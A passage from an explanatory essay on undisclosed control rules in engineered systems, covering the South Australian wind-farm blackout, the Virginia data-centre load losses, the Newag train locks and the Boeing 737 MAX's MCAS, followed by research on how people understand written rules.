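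Enbridge responded to that spill with a rule that did not depend on staff reading the alarms correctly. If they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes, they had to shut the line down. On the morning of 26 July, they ran the line for about an hour and then for another half hour. *Compliance verification*, by the National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator, also notes that the company did not follow its approved procedures. One operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the ten minutes because column separation was so often the explanation and more pumping usually fixed it.

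## What happens when operators do not know what the vendor's equipment will do?

At Marshall, Enbridge's own software specialists knew the part of the leak alarm's rule that the control room was missing. Before the blackout in South Australia on 28 September 2016, neither the grid operator nor the owners of five of the wind farms that used it knew about the rule that shut down much of the state's wind power. The rule was simpler than any at Marshall. It stopped a turbine if the voltage dipped three times within 120 seconds.

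Such rules are called ride-through settings. A short circuit on a power line pulls down the voltage over a wide area until relays disconnect the line, usually in about a tenth of a second. If generators and large customers disconnected at every dip, small faults would grow into large ones, so grid operators want generators and customers to stay connected, or "ride through" the dip. A ride-through setting specifies how deep or long a dip can be, or how many dips can occur, before the equipment disconnects or cuts its power.

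### Six dips in South Australia

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. Five faults and one failed attempt to reconnect a damaged line caused six voltage dips in 88 seconds. The times and voltages here and below come from *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), a report by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the south and east of the country.

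Eight wind farms had turbines that counted the dips. Five used Suzlon turbines, which tolerated two dips in two minutes and stopped at the third. At the other three, Hornsdale and the two halves of Snowtown 2, the turbines tolerated five dips and stopped at the sixth.

| Time | Voltage at Davenport substation | Count at the Suzlon farms | Count at Hornsdale and Snowtown 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | 85% of normal | 0 | 1 |
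| 16:17:33 | 60% | 1 | 2 |
| 16:17:59 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| 16:18:08 | 40% | 3 (stop) | 4 |
| 16:18:13 | 40% | | 5 |
| 16:18:14 | 40% | | 6 (stop) |

The Suzlon turbines counted only dips that took the voltage below 80%, so they did not count the first one. A few stood where the later dips were shallower, so they never counted three and kept running. The turbines at another farm, Waterloo, had a limit of ten and kept running through all six dips.

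In less than seven seconds the state lost 456 MW of wind power, a quarter of what its customers were using. By AEMO's figures for each farm, about 392 MW of this was lost at the eight farms with a limit, although high winds stopped some of those turbines. The rest came from a ninth farm, Mt Millar, whose turbines cut their power to zero during any deep voltage dip and recover slowly.

Extra power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to fill the gap. Within another 0.7 seconds the flow was so high that automatic protection disconnected the main link between the states, and South Australia lost a further 900 MW. The grid had a scheme for cutting off some customers to save the rest, but the frequency collapsed before its relays and breakers could act, which took 150 to 250 milliseconds. About 850,000 customers lost power. AEMC's *Mechanisms to enhance resilience in the power system*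 (2019), a review by the commission that writes Australia's electricity rules, cites a business group's estimate that the blackout cost A$367 million.

AEMO later simulated the same afternoon without the limits on repeated dips. In the simulation, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even when AEMO assumed that high winds had shut down another 200 MW of turbines. This is only a simulation, but it is good evidence that the storm damage alone would not have blacked out the state at that moment.

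### What AEMO and the owners knew

AEMO had a procedure for finding out how wind farms respond to faults. Before a farm connects, its owner submits a computer model of the turbines, and AEMO simulates faults on it, usually the ones that pull the voltage lowest and last longest. Once the farm is running, AEMO checks the model against recordings of unplanned faults, because causing a short circuit on purpose could endanger the grid.

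None of the affected farms' models included the limit, so AEMO's simulations could not have shown a turbine stopping at the third dip. The recordings did not help either, since nobody had reported a wind farm having trouble with repeated faults. The programs Claude recovered from recordings had the same weakness with rules that had never acted.

Like AEMO, the owners of the Suzlon farms did not know about the limit, which Suzlon had designed and applied itself. Pacific Hydro, which ran the Clements Gap farm, learned of it only after the blackout, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Pacific Hydro Clements Gap Pty Ltd* (2021). The energy company AGL was also unaware of the limit at its four farms near Hallett, according to the court's *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL HP 1 Pty Ltd* (2022). For Snowtown 2, the court accepted only that the owner had not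 known that Siemens's settings lacked approval. That finding does not establish whether the owner knew of the limit itself.

The owners and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) had agreed these facts, and ignorance counted in the owners' favour when the judges set penalties. But the AER had little reason to accept a false excuse, and the limit's absence from the models also suggests that the owners did not know about it. InDaily's *Wind farms blindsided by "sleeping dog" shutdown system* supports this too, quoting an unnamed wind farm operator at second hand. The operator called the limit a "sleeping dog of an alarm", said it was missing from the list of alarms, and planned to search the turbines for anything else that nobody had mentioned.

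### What the courts ruled

The AER sued the owners of all eight farms. Australia's electricity rules allow a generator to use such protection settings only if the network company and AEMO have approved them in writing, and neither had approved these. All the owners admitted the breach, and the court imposed penalties that the two sides had agreed: A$3.5 million for AGL, A$1.1 million for Pacific Hydro, A$1 million for the owner of Snowtown 2, and A$550,000 for the owner of Hornsdale, according to the AER.

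The judges accepted that the breaches were unintentional but called them serious, because AEMO had relied on incomplete information when deciding how to run the grid safely. They did not rule that the settings had caused the blackout. The AER had made that claim against AGL and Pacific Hydro but dropped it before judgment, so the court did not have to weigh AEMO's simulation.

The law therefore already required disclosure in 2016, but it placed the duty on the owners, who could not disclose a setting that their supplier had never mentioned. The court's criticism of Pacific Hydro for not examining its turbines in over three years is fair. But neither the rules nor the farm's agreed performance standards stated how many dips a turbine had to survive, so Pacific Hydro had no obvious reason to look for a limit on the number.

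The limit was easy to change once people knew about it. Within a week of the blackout, Suzlon had reset the Clements Gap turbines to stop only at the 15th, 17th or 20th dip. The manufacturers told AEMO that they had set limits to spare the towers and drive trains from repeated stress, and to let the resistors that absorb surplus energy cool down between dips. These reasons are sensible, but the old limit of two evidently left a very wide margin. On 3 March 2017 three severe faults struck the South Australian grid within two seconds, and the Suzlon farms that were running stayed connected through all three. AEMO thinks some or all of their turbines would have disconnected under the old settings.

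### Three dips in a minute in Virginia

Large customers can surprise grid operators in the opposite way, by suddenly using less power. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia disconnected from the grid after a fault on a single transmission line. Grid operators had not expected this, and none of their equipment had disconnected the load.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the loss to a combination of two sets of rules. The first set, the utility's, included auto-reclosing. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning, so relays often reconnect a line automatically after a pause. That evening a lightning arrester (a device that protects a line from surges) had failed permanently, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another voltage dip.

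The second set of rules was inside the data centres. When the voltage dips, a data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over from the grid, usually with batteries. Owners told NERC that some sites also count the dips. After too many, typically three within one minute, the site switches to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand.

The last column below applies this typical rule to the times that NERC published.

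| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Dips in the past 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

The count reached three at the third dip, and about 1,260 MW immediately left the grid. By then the voltage had been low for a total of 166 milliseconds. The load stayed off the grid for hours because the counting rule latches, like DRY_TRIP in the tank example. Data centres with a flywheel and diesel UPS also usually need someone to switch them back, so the counter may not account for the whole loss, but NERC attributes most of it to the counter.

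Small changes to either set of rules would have avoided this. A data centre with a limit of five would not have reached it, because there were at most four dips in any minute. A limit of three would also have been safe if the utility had waited more than a minute between each pair of dips. The last three dips missed setting off the rule a second time by less than half a second.

POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an opinion article by Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames a lack of coordination. Each setting made sense to the people who chose it. Switching to batteries too early does a data centre almost no harm, while switching too late can bring down its servers. But the utility designed its reclosing, and the data centres their counters, without accounting for the other.

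No serious harm followed. The frequency rose slightly, and the voltage climbed to 7% above normal, so operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment.

### A larger loss two years later

On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure put another line in northern Virginia out of service. PJM, the regional grid operator, says data centres disconnected in two waves. In the first, they dropped 2,970 MW as relays cleared the fault. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused other data centres to drop another 1,099 MW. Demand across PJM's area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW and the largest event of its kind that PJM has experienced. PJM brought generation and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

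PJM's account is based on preliminary findings. Its officials say the data centres are too sensitive to changes in voltage and disconnect too early. PJM does not mention a counting rule, which would be an odd explanation for the first wave because PJM describes only one fault.

By then NERC's review of the 2024 event had been public for 18 months, so any grid operator could have known that data centres count voltage dips, but this was little help in predicting what a particular site would do. NERC had warned that there were many variations, depending on the controls of numerous equipment vendors and each owner's choices. The second wave was even harder to predict, because those data centres were responding to a voltage rise that other data centres had caused.

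Regulators had started to act before the July event. In April 2026 NERC (2026) circulated a draft alert on how utilities should model, study and monitor data centres. It could not regulate the data centres directly because they were not registered with it. In the final version, issued in May, NERC asks planners to collect each site's UPS settings and details of when and how quickly the site reconnects. On 16 July FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year.

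Draft standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM said in August that the first set of standards would not specify which disturbances a data centre has to ride through. It expects NERC to cover that in 2027. Texas already has its own ride-through requirements, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

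### Locks on Polish trains

The Polish train manufacturer Newag has been accused of deliberately disabling its trains for commercial gain, an accusation nobody has made against the wind turbine makers or the data centres. In 2022 an independent workshop overhauled several Newag trains for a regional railway, and afterwards they would not start, although the workshop had followed the manual. The workshop hired three engineers from the security group Dragon Sector, who copied the compiled code from the trains' control computers and reverse engineered it.

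In a 2023 talk, *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*, the engineers Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz reported that the software contained undisclosed locks. One stopped a train from moving under its own power after it had stood still for about ten days, as it might during an overhaul. Another version checked the train's satellite position against the coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. They also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released a lock.

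Newag denies putting any function in its software that would stop its trains from working or limit who could repair them. It has called the allegations slander and suggested someone else may have tampered with the code. It also sued the engineers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. At the end of 2024, that lawsuit and several official investigations, two of them criminal, were still pending, and no court had decided whether Newag was responsible for the locks.

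The engineers' findings are detailed, but their client competed with Newag for repair work. Regardless of who wrote the locks, the railway had been running trains with software rules it did not know about. Specialists found those rules only after a fleet would not start, and it took them months.

### Why vendors keep their logic to themselves

A vendor has ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a good control program. A manufacturer that guarantees a turbine for years may not want its customer to weaken the turbine's protection. Locked software is also harder for untrained staff or intruders to alter. Control over repairs can be worth a lot of money, which is the motive Newag's critics allege.

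In South Australia, engineers at Suzlon and Siemens probably regarded the limit as an internal detail that protected the machine, and probably nobody had asked them how many dips it allowed. Secrecy seems a less likely explanation, because the companies changed the settings at Clements Gap and Snowtown 2 within two weeks of the blackout, which suggests that they were not guarding a valuable secret. NERC likewise learned about the data centres' counting rule by talking to their owners.

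A legal right to inspect a vendor's code would help a railway that suspects a hidden lock. It would have done less for AGL, which had no reason to suspect anything, so anyone reading the turbine software would not have known what to look for. Including a standard question in the connection paperwork ("How many dips, in how long, before the turbine stops?") would have been far easier.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

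Disclosure worked in South Australia once it happened. From 3 October 2016, five days after the blackout, AEMO treated the simultaneous loss of several wind farms as a realistic event and capped their combined output until the owners had raised the turbines' fault limits. It could do this because the rule was so short that anyone with the limit and a list of fault times could work out by hand when a turbine would stop.

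A computer model is a more demanding form of disclosure because it has to reproduce the equipment's behaviour. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) explains that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, requires detailed models to check whether data centres can meet its ride-through rules. But AEMO's models failed because their makers had left out the feature that mattered. A model is useful for this purpose only if somebody has compared it with the equipment's actual settings, including those that have never been triggered.

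Some settings may also be impossible to obtain. After the blackout, AEMO asked every wind farm in South Australia about its limit. Two operators had not replied by the time of AEMO's final report, and a third said it could not provide the information.

Planners can deal with such gaps by assuming the worst. Savalia reports that ERCOT tells them to treat a data centre with doubtful settings as one that disconnects whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and does not reconnect. All six dips in the 2024 Virginia event were deeper and longer than that, so a planner using this assumption would have predicted a loss at the first dip instead of the third. The timing would have been wrong, but the prediction would still have been a useful warning. The assumption also gives owners a reason to disclose, since a site that documents better performance gets a more favourable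 model.

Even complete disclosure by each owner would not show how their equipment behaves together. To foresee the 2024 loss, somebody would have had to compare the data centres' counting rule with the utility's reclosing times. Savalia therefore asks utilities to publish their reclosing practices too. Identical equipment adds to the problem, because a limit that is harmless in one turbine can remove hundreds of megawatts when many farms use the same model. AEMO recommended a new process for managing this risk. The AEMC went further and proposed a yearly review of threats to the whole grid, along with powers for AEMO to run the grid more cautiously in extreme weather, even when it cannot identify which equipment might fail.

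Disclosing the settings also does not reveal the equipment's current state. A turbine that has counted two voltage dips produces the same power as one that has counted none, but the next dip will stop only the turbine that has counted two. Displaying the count would not have prevented the South Australian blackout, because the last chance to act passed within seconds. For a grid, disclosure mainly helps people who plan months ahead. Someone who must respond while the equipment is acting, like the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX when its MCAS software pushed the nose down, needs to know the rule beforehand and recognise that it is operating.

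## Was the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS opaque or only undisclosed?

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings, and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that followed a written rule, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash but had described it to airlines before the second, so the two crashes offer a rough test of how much disclosure helps pilots.

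The most detailed history of MCAS is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements of blame therefore call for caution, but its facts about MCAS come mostly from Boeing's emails and test records, and from other inquiries.

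### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more efficient Airbus by putting larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. On the MAX, the engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. In a tight test turn, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, which broke a rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing used software.

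MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots move the same surface with switches on the control wheel, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. This is called trimming. Based on the description in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the rule on the planes that crashed was roughly this:

```
IF    the autopilot is off
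AND   the flaps are fully retracted
AND   the angle of attack is above a threshold
      (which depends on the plane's speed)
AND   the pilots have not trimmed in the last 5 seconds
THEN  move the stabiliser to push the nose down
```

When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse a movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started another movement 5 seconds after they let go. Each movement lasted up to 10 seconds and turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

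The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them, switching sides from one flight to the next. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the third condition was always true, and trimming delayed the next MCAS movement by only 5 seconds. To use a made-up figure, if the pilots reversed 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place after five rounds, as far as if they had ignored one whole movement. A series of movements could therefore be much more dangerous than a single one.

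Boeing's first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and it acted only at higher speeds, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were unusually high. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

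Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on the KC-46, a military refuelling plane. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

### How MCAS left the manuals

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, after only a lecture or computer course with a test, lasting no more than 16 hours. MCAS, a new flight-control function, threatened that goal. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised that MCAS was new, there might be "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabiliser. According to an entry in Boeing's tracking database, the reason was cost, because every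 new name meant changes to manuals and training.

On 30 March 2016 the leaders of the MAX programme approved the stronger MCAS. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, describing it as "completely transparent to the flight crew". Engineers use "transparent" to describe something users will not notice, which is nearly the opposite of what Creel means by transparency. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it.

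Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that the manual was meant to contain what pilots need to fly the plane, and that more detail would not have been useful. The principle is reasonable in general, since no pilot can learn every line of an airliner's software, but it is strange to apply it to a function that could put the plane into a dive. His explanation also doesn't match well with the 2013 record, which is about cost and certification.

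### Who understood it?

Boeing denies hiding MCAS from the FAA. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators by name, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. In 2014, Boeing showed Southwest Airlines two slides about MCAS, but these described the earlier, weaker version, and Southwest's pilots did not receive the information.

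The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, partly supports Boeing. In passages the committee quotes, the panel says the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but the information was so fragmented, and went to such disconnected groups, that its implications were hard to recognise. Boeing never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA first received a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, when it reviewed the system after the Lion Air crash. Until then, as at the water utility, different people at the FAA each knew part of how the system worked.

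Some people at Boeing did not understand MCAS either. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, later told committee staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could act repeatedly. In December 2015 another engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could be a problem. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his trim, a third engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

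Another Boeing engineer saw the danger more clearly, writing that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider it a safety problem. At a meeting that month, Boeing decided against a redesign. Its experts reasoned that pilots could handle repeated movements with familiar techniques, and that repeated movements were no worse than one. Boeing later told the FAA that this reasoning was in an email summarising the meeting but not in the formal certification records, so anyone who relied on those records would have found the rule but not the reasons for it.

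Boeing only partly understood MCAS. It knew the rule and could have told pilots about it at any time, but it had not worked out how the rule would affect a crew with a broken sensor, so it could not have disclosed that.

### A warning tied to an optional dial

Pilots should at least have had a warning that the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors differed. The MAX's standard AOA DISAGREE alert was supposed to light up when the readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but it didn't work on over 80% of the planes.

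The fault came from a fix to an earlier problem. In May 2015 Boeing told Collins, the company that wrote the display software, that the warning could appear even when one sensor was giving no valid data. Collins made the software check that a dial showing the angle of attack was on the screen before it displayed the warning. But the dial was an optional extra, and fewer than 20% of the planes had it.

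| Version | Condition for the warning |
|---|---|
| Intended | Readings differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds |
| After the repair | Readings differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, and the dial is on the screen |

Boeing accepted the software after tests showed that it fixed the original problem. The company missed the new problem the software created, much as an engineer might edit one rung of a ladder program without noticing the effect on another.

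Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. It decided not to fix the mistake until 2020, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 planes without a working warning. Its August 2018 manual for Lion Air still described the warning as if it worked. That was worse than leaving it out, because a pilot who trusted the manual would take the absence of a warning to mean that the sensors agreed.

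Boeing and the FAA have said that the warning was not critical to safety, and it required no particular action from the crew. But the readings on the Lion Air plane differed by about 20 degrees, twice the threshold. Indonesia's investigators concluded that, before the fatal flight, a working warning could have alerted an earlier crew, and then the mechanics, to a possible sensor problem.

### Three flights with a bad sensor

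The day before it crashed, the Lion Air plane carried passengers from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault and landed safely. A mechanic in Denpasar had replaced its left sensor with a refurbished one that was wrongly calibrated. This table compares that flight with the two that crashed, using mainly the NTSB's summary of the flight recorders.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
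|---|---|---|---|
| Error in left sensor | About 20° too high | About 20° too high | Up to about 59° too high |
| First movement by MCAS | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Electric trim | Crew cut it off | Crew used it to the end | Crew cut it off, then apparently restored it |
| Had Boeing described MCAS to airlines? | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

On all three flights, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started soon after take-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also wrong, and disagreed with the first officer's. Each time, one failed sensor caused both problems, but none of the warnings identified it. The stick shaker was especially misleading because pilots usually respond to a stall by lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing.

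On the flight to Jakarta, the crew corrected the trim several times before they noticed that the plane was trimming itself nose-down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told the other two what to do. The captain used two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. When he restored power, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They had never heard of MCAS, but to stop it they only needed to see that something was moving the stabiliser and know how to cut the power.

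After landing, the captain reported a warning light and disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

That crew also reversed the first movement with the trim switches, and MCAS activated again 5 seconds later. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, but the crew had no way of knowing that and retracted the flaps. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, but they only partly countered the last few. A pilot who knew the rule might well have left the flaps out, so this is the best evidence that disclosure could have prevented the first crash.

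Euronews (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to malfunctions of the automated flight controls.

### The pilot who reacts in four seconds

Boeing had assumed that a false activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the motor keeps driving the stabiliser towards its limit. Pilots train for this fault, and Boeing expected them to respond within about four seconds. If the stabiliser moves 2.5 degrees in 10 seconds at a steady speed, it will have moved 1 degree when a pilot responds after four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the response takes 10 seconds.

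Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take longer than the four seconds it assumed. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to cut off a runaway stabiliser, too late to stop the plane from going too fast, and called the result "catastrophic". Another responded in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Boeing mentioned the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that it told the FAA. The test shows that four seconds was an unsafe figure to rely on, even for a professional test pilot. However, it involved a tight turn and took place before MCAS was redesigned, so it does not show what would happen just after take-off.

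Boeing took the four-second figure from FAA guidance. The international panel found no studies supporting that guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents often take much longer.

The NTSB also criticised how Boeing tested the danger of a false activation. Boeing made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this, so its pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting speed and altitude readings. Based on these tests and its assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how many simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB announcement that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

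The flight recorder data support this. On all three flights, MCAS completed a first movement of 9 or 10 seconds before the pilots trimmed against it. They may have pulled on the column sooner, but none cut off the motor until MCAS had made at least two movements.

A real runaway is also easier to recognise because it keeps going. MCAS stopped after 10 seconds, or when the pilots used their switches, and each time the problem could have seemed over. The Indonesian report adds that a crew unaware of MCAS might have mistaken it for Speed Trim, a system that Boeing had chosen to present as including MCAS.

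### Was it only undisclosed?

Before the first crash, MCAS was a clear case of opacity through secrecy. Pilots did not know it existed, although its rule was short enough to explain in a paragraph. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing gave almost exactly that explanation in a bulletin to airlines. According to the bulletin, a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time, and this could start again 5 seconds after the pilots released their trim switches. Neither the bulletin nor the FAA's emergency directive the next day named MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November.

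If Boeing could explain the rule in eight days, it could have explained it before the plane entered service. The turbines' limit on voltage dips in South Australia could also have been explained beforehand. MCAS differed in that Boeing had put it in the manual and then asked to take it out.

The Ethiopian crash suggests that knowing the rule was not enough. The recorders cannot show how much the pilots knew about MCAS, but they did use the cutout switches, as the bulletin recommended. MCAS had moved the stabiliser twice before they discussed the switches, and they used them at least 17 seconds after the first movement began.

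By then the plane was badly out of trim. The captain had reversed only part of the first movement. He fully reversed the second, but the plane still needed a constant pull on the column to stay level. With the motor off, the pilots could trim only by hand. The recorder shows two brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before the crash, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS acted again 5 seconds later, and the nose dropped.

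The Ethiopian crew did not follow the FAA's directive, which had told pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. But following it would have left them holding a heavy column in a plane they had not managed to trim. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected movements the column became "too heavy" to move. The Ethiopian pilots had corrected most of the movements on their flight, so their column was probably lighter, but they were in serious trouble even after identifying the right switches.

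The pilots' main difficulty at the end was therefore physical. They seem to have recognised the problem, but too late to recover easily. The crash is good evidence that disclosure cannot make a dangerous design safe. It is weaker evidence that a short rule is hard to understand, because the pilots had only seconds to apply it while a false stall warning shook the control column.

The disclosure was also minimal. The bulletin listed the separate warnings that a bad sensor could cause, but did not prepare pilots to face many of them at once. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading, with no test afterwards. A crew that had practised the failure in a realistic simulator would have had a better chance of recognising it during the first movement, when there was still time to restore the trim. The second crash provides little evidence about how well disclosure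 works when it includes that kind of practice.

### The redesign and the new duty to disclose

In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing said that the revised MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overcome its movement with the control column. These changes brought MCAS much closer to the version on the KC-46 and made the pilots' knowledge of it less critical. A single failed sensor should no longer trigger it, and a crew that did not recognise a false movement could still fly the plane. Boeing also promised to add the missing information to its manuals and training. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

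The NTSB had asked for changes that went beyond MCAS. It recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond quickly and correctly to a failure test that assumption against all the warnings the failure could produce. It also asked for displays that help pilots find the most urgent action when several warnings appear together. A better manual could not do this, because pilots must identify the failure before they can recall the right page.

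In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. This requirement would have covered MCAS. It would have helped less in the case of the engineer who believed that MCAS shut down when its sensor failed, because manufacturers can only disclose failures they know about.

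## Are written rules easier for people to follow than trained models?

Boeing could explain MCAS in a paragraph, but someone can read a rule without being able to use it. With the tank, following one rule means working out what it does in a given case, for example that the pump should be running because the float switch has been closed for 25 seconds. Simulating a program means predicting what several rules do together, such as when DRY_TRIP holds the pump off. Diagnosing a fault means working backwards from an idle pump to a cause such as a jammed switch or a closed valve. People who are good at following a rule may still be poor at diagnosis.

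### Following a rule on a page

People follow small rules very well when they can see them. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 data-mining researchers, other computing staff and students on decision trees, which are branching diagrams of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The trees had at most 11 end points. Respondents were correct 97.6% of the time when they had to put an example into the right category, but only 72.8% of the time when they had to discover something in the tree, such as a property that is unusual for a bird. Data-mining experts scored 89% on the discovery questions and students 64%.

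The number of branches between the top of the tree and the answer slowed respondents more than the total number of end points. Similarly, the number of rungs between a pump and the cause may matter more to an engineer tracing that pump than the length of the whole program. Respondents also rated a tree with meaningful names as clearly easier to understand than one with random names, by an average of 1.54 on a scale that ran to 3. This fits the trouble engineers have with programs whose meaningful names have been lost.

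Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of a set of rules more systematically. They invented rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online but analysed data from only 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules.

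Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer, so a set of ten rules took eight or nine seconds longer than a set of two. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. DRY_TRIP in a ladder program is such a concept, because the reader has to find out what it stands for before using it. Neither change significantly affected accuracy.

The type of question mattered much more. Some questions asked whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one input changed. In the experiment on size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these than to make a recommendation themselves, and their odds of being right were only about a fifth as high. This is a problem for diagnosis, which depends on questions like "Would the pump be running if the float switch had closed?"

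The form of the rules also affects how easily people follow them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people read independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than an ordered list of if-then-else rules. In an ordered list, the fifth rule applies only if the first four do not, so people can't interpret it on its own. Ladder logic has a similar problem, since a later rung can override an earlier one. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) reports that people were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with trees or written rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, these participants were business students who had never used any of the formats.

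People's opinions of a rule are a poor guide to how well they understand it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), online volunteers chose which of two rules they found more plausible. They did not favour the shorter rules, and on two of the datasets they preferred longer ones.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

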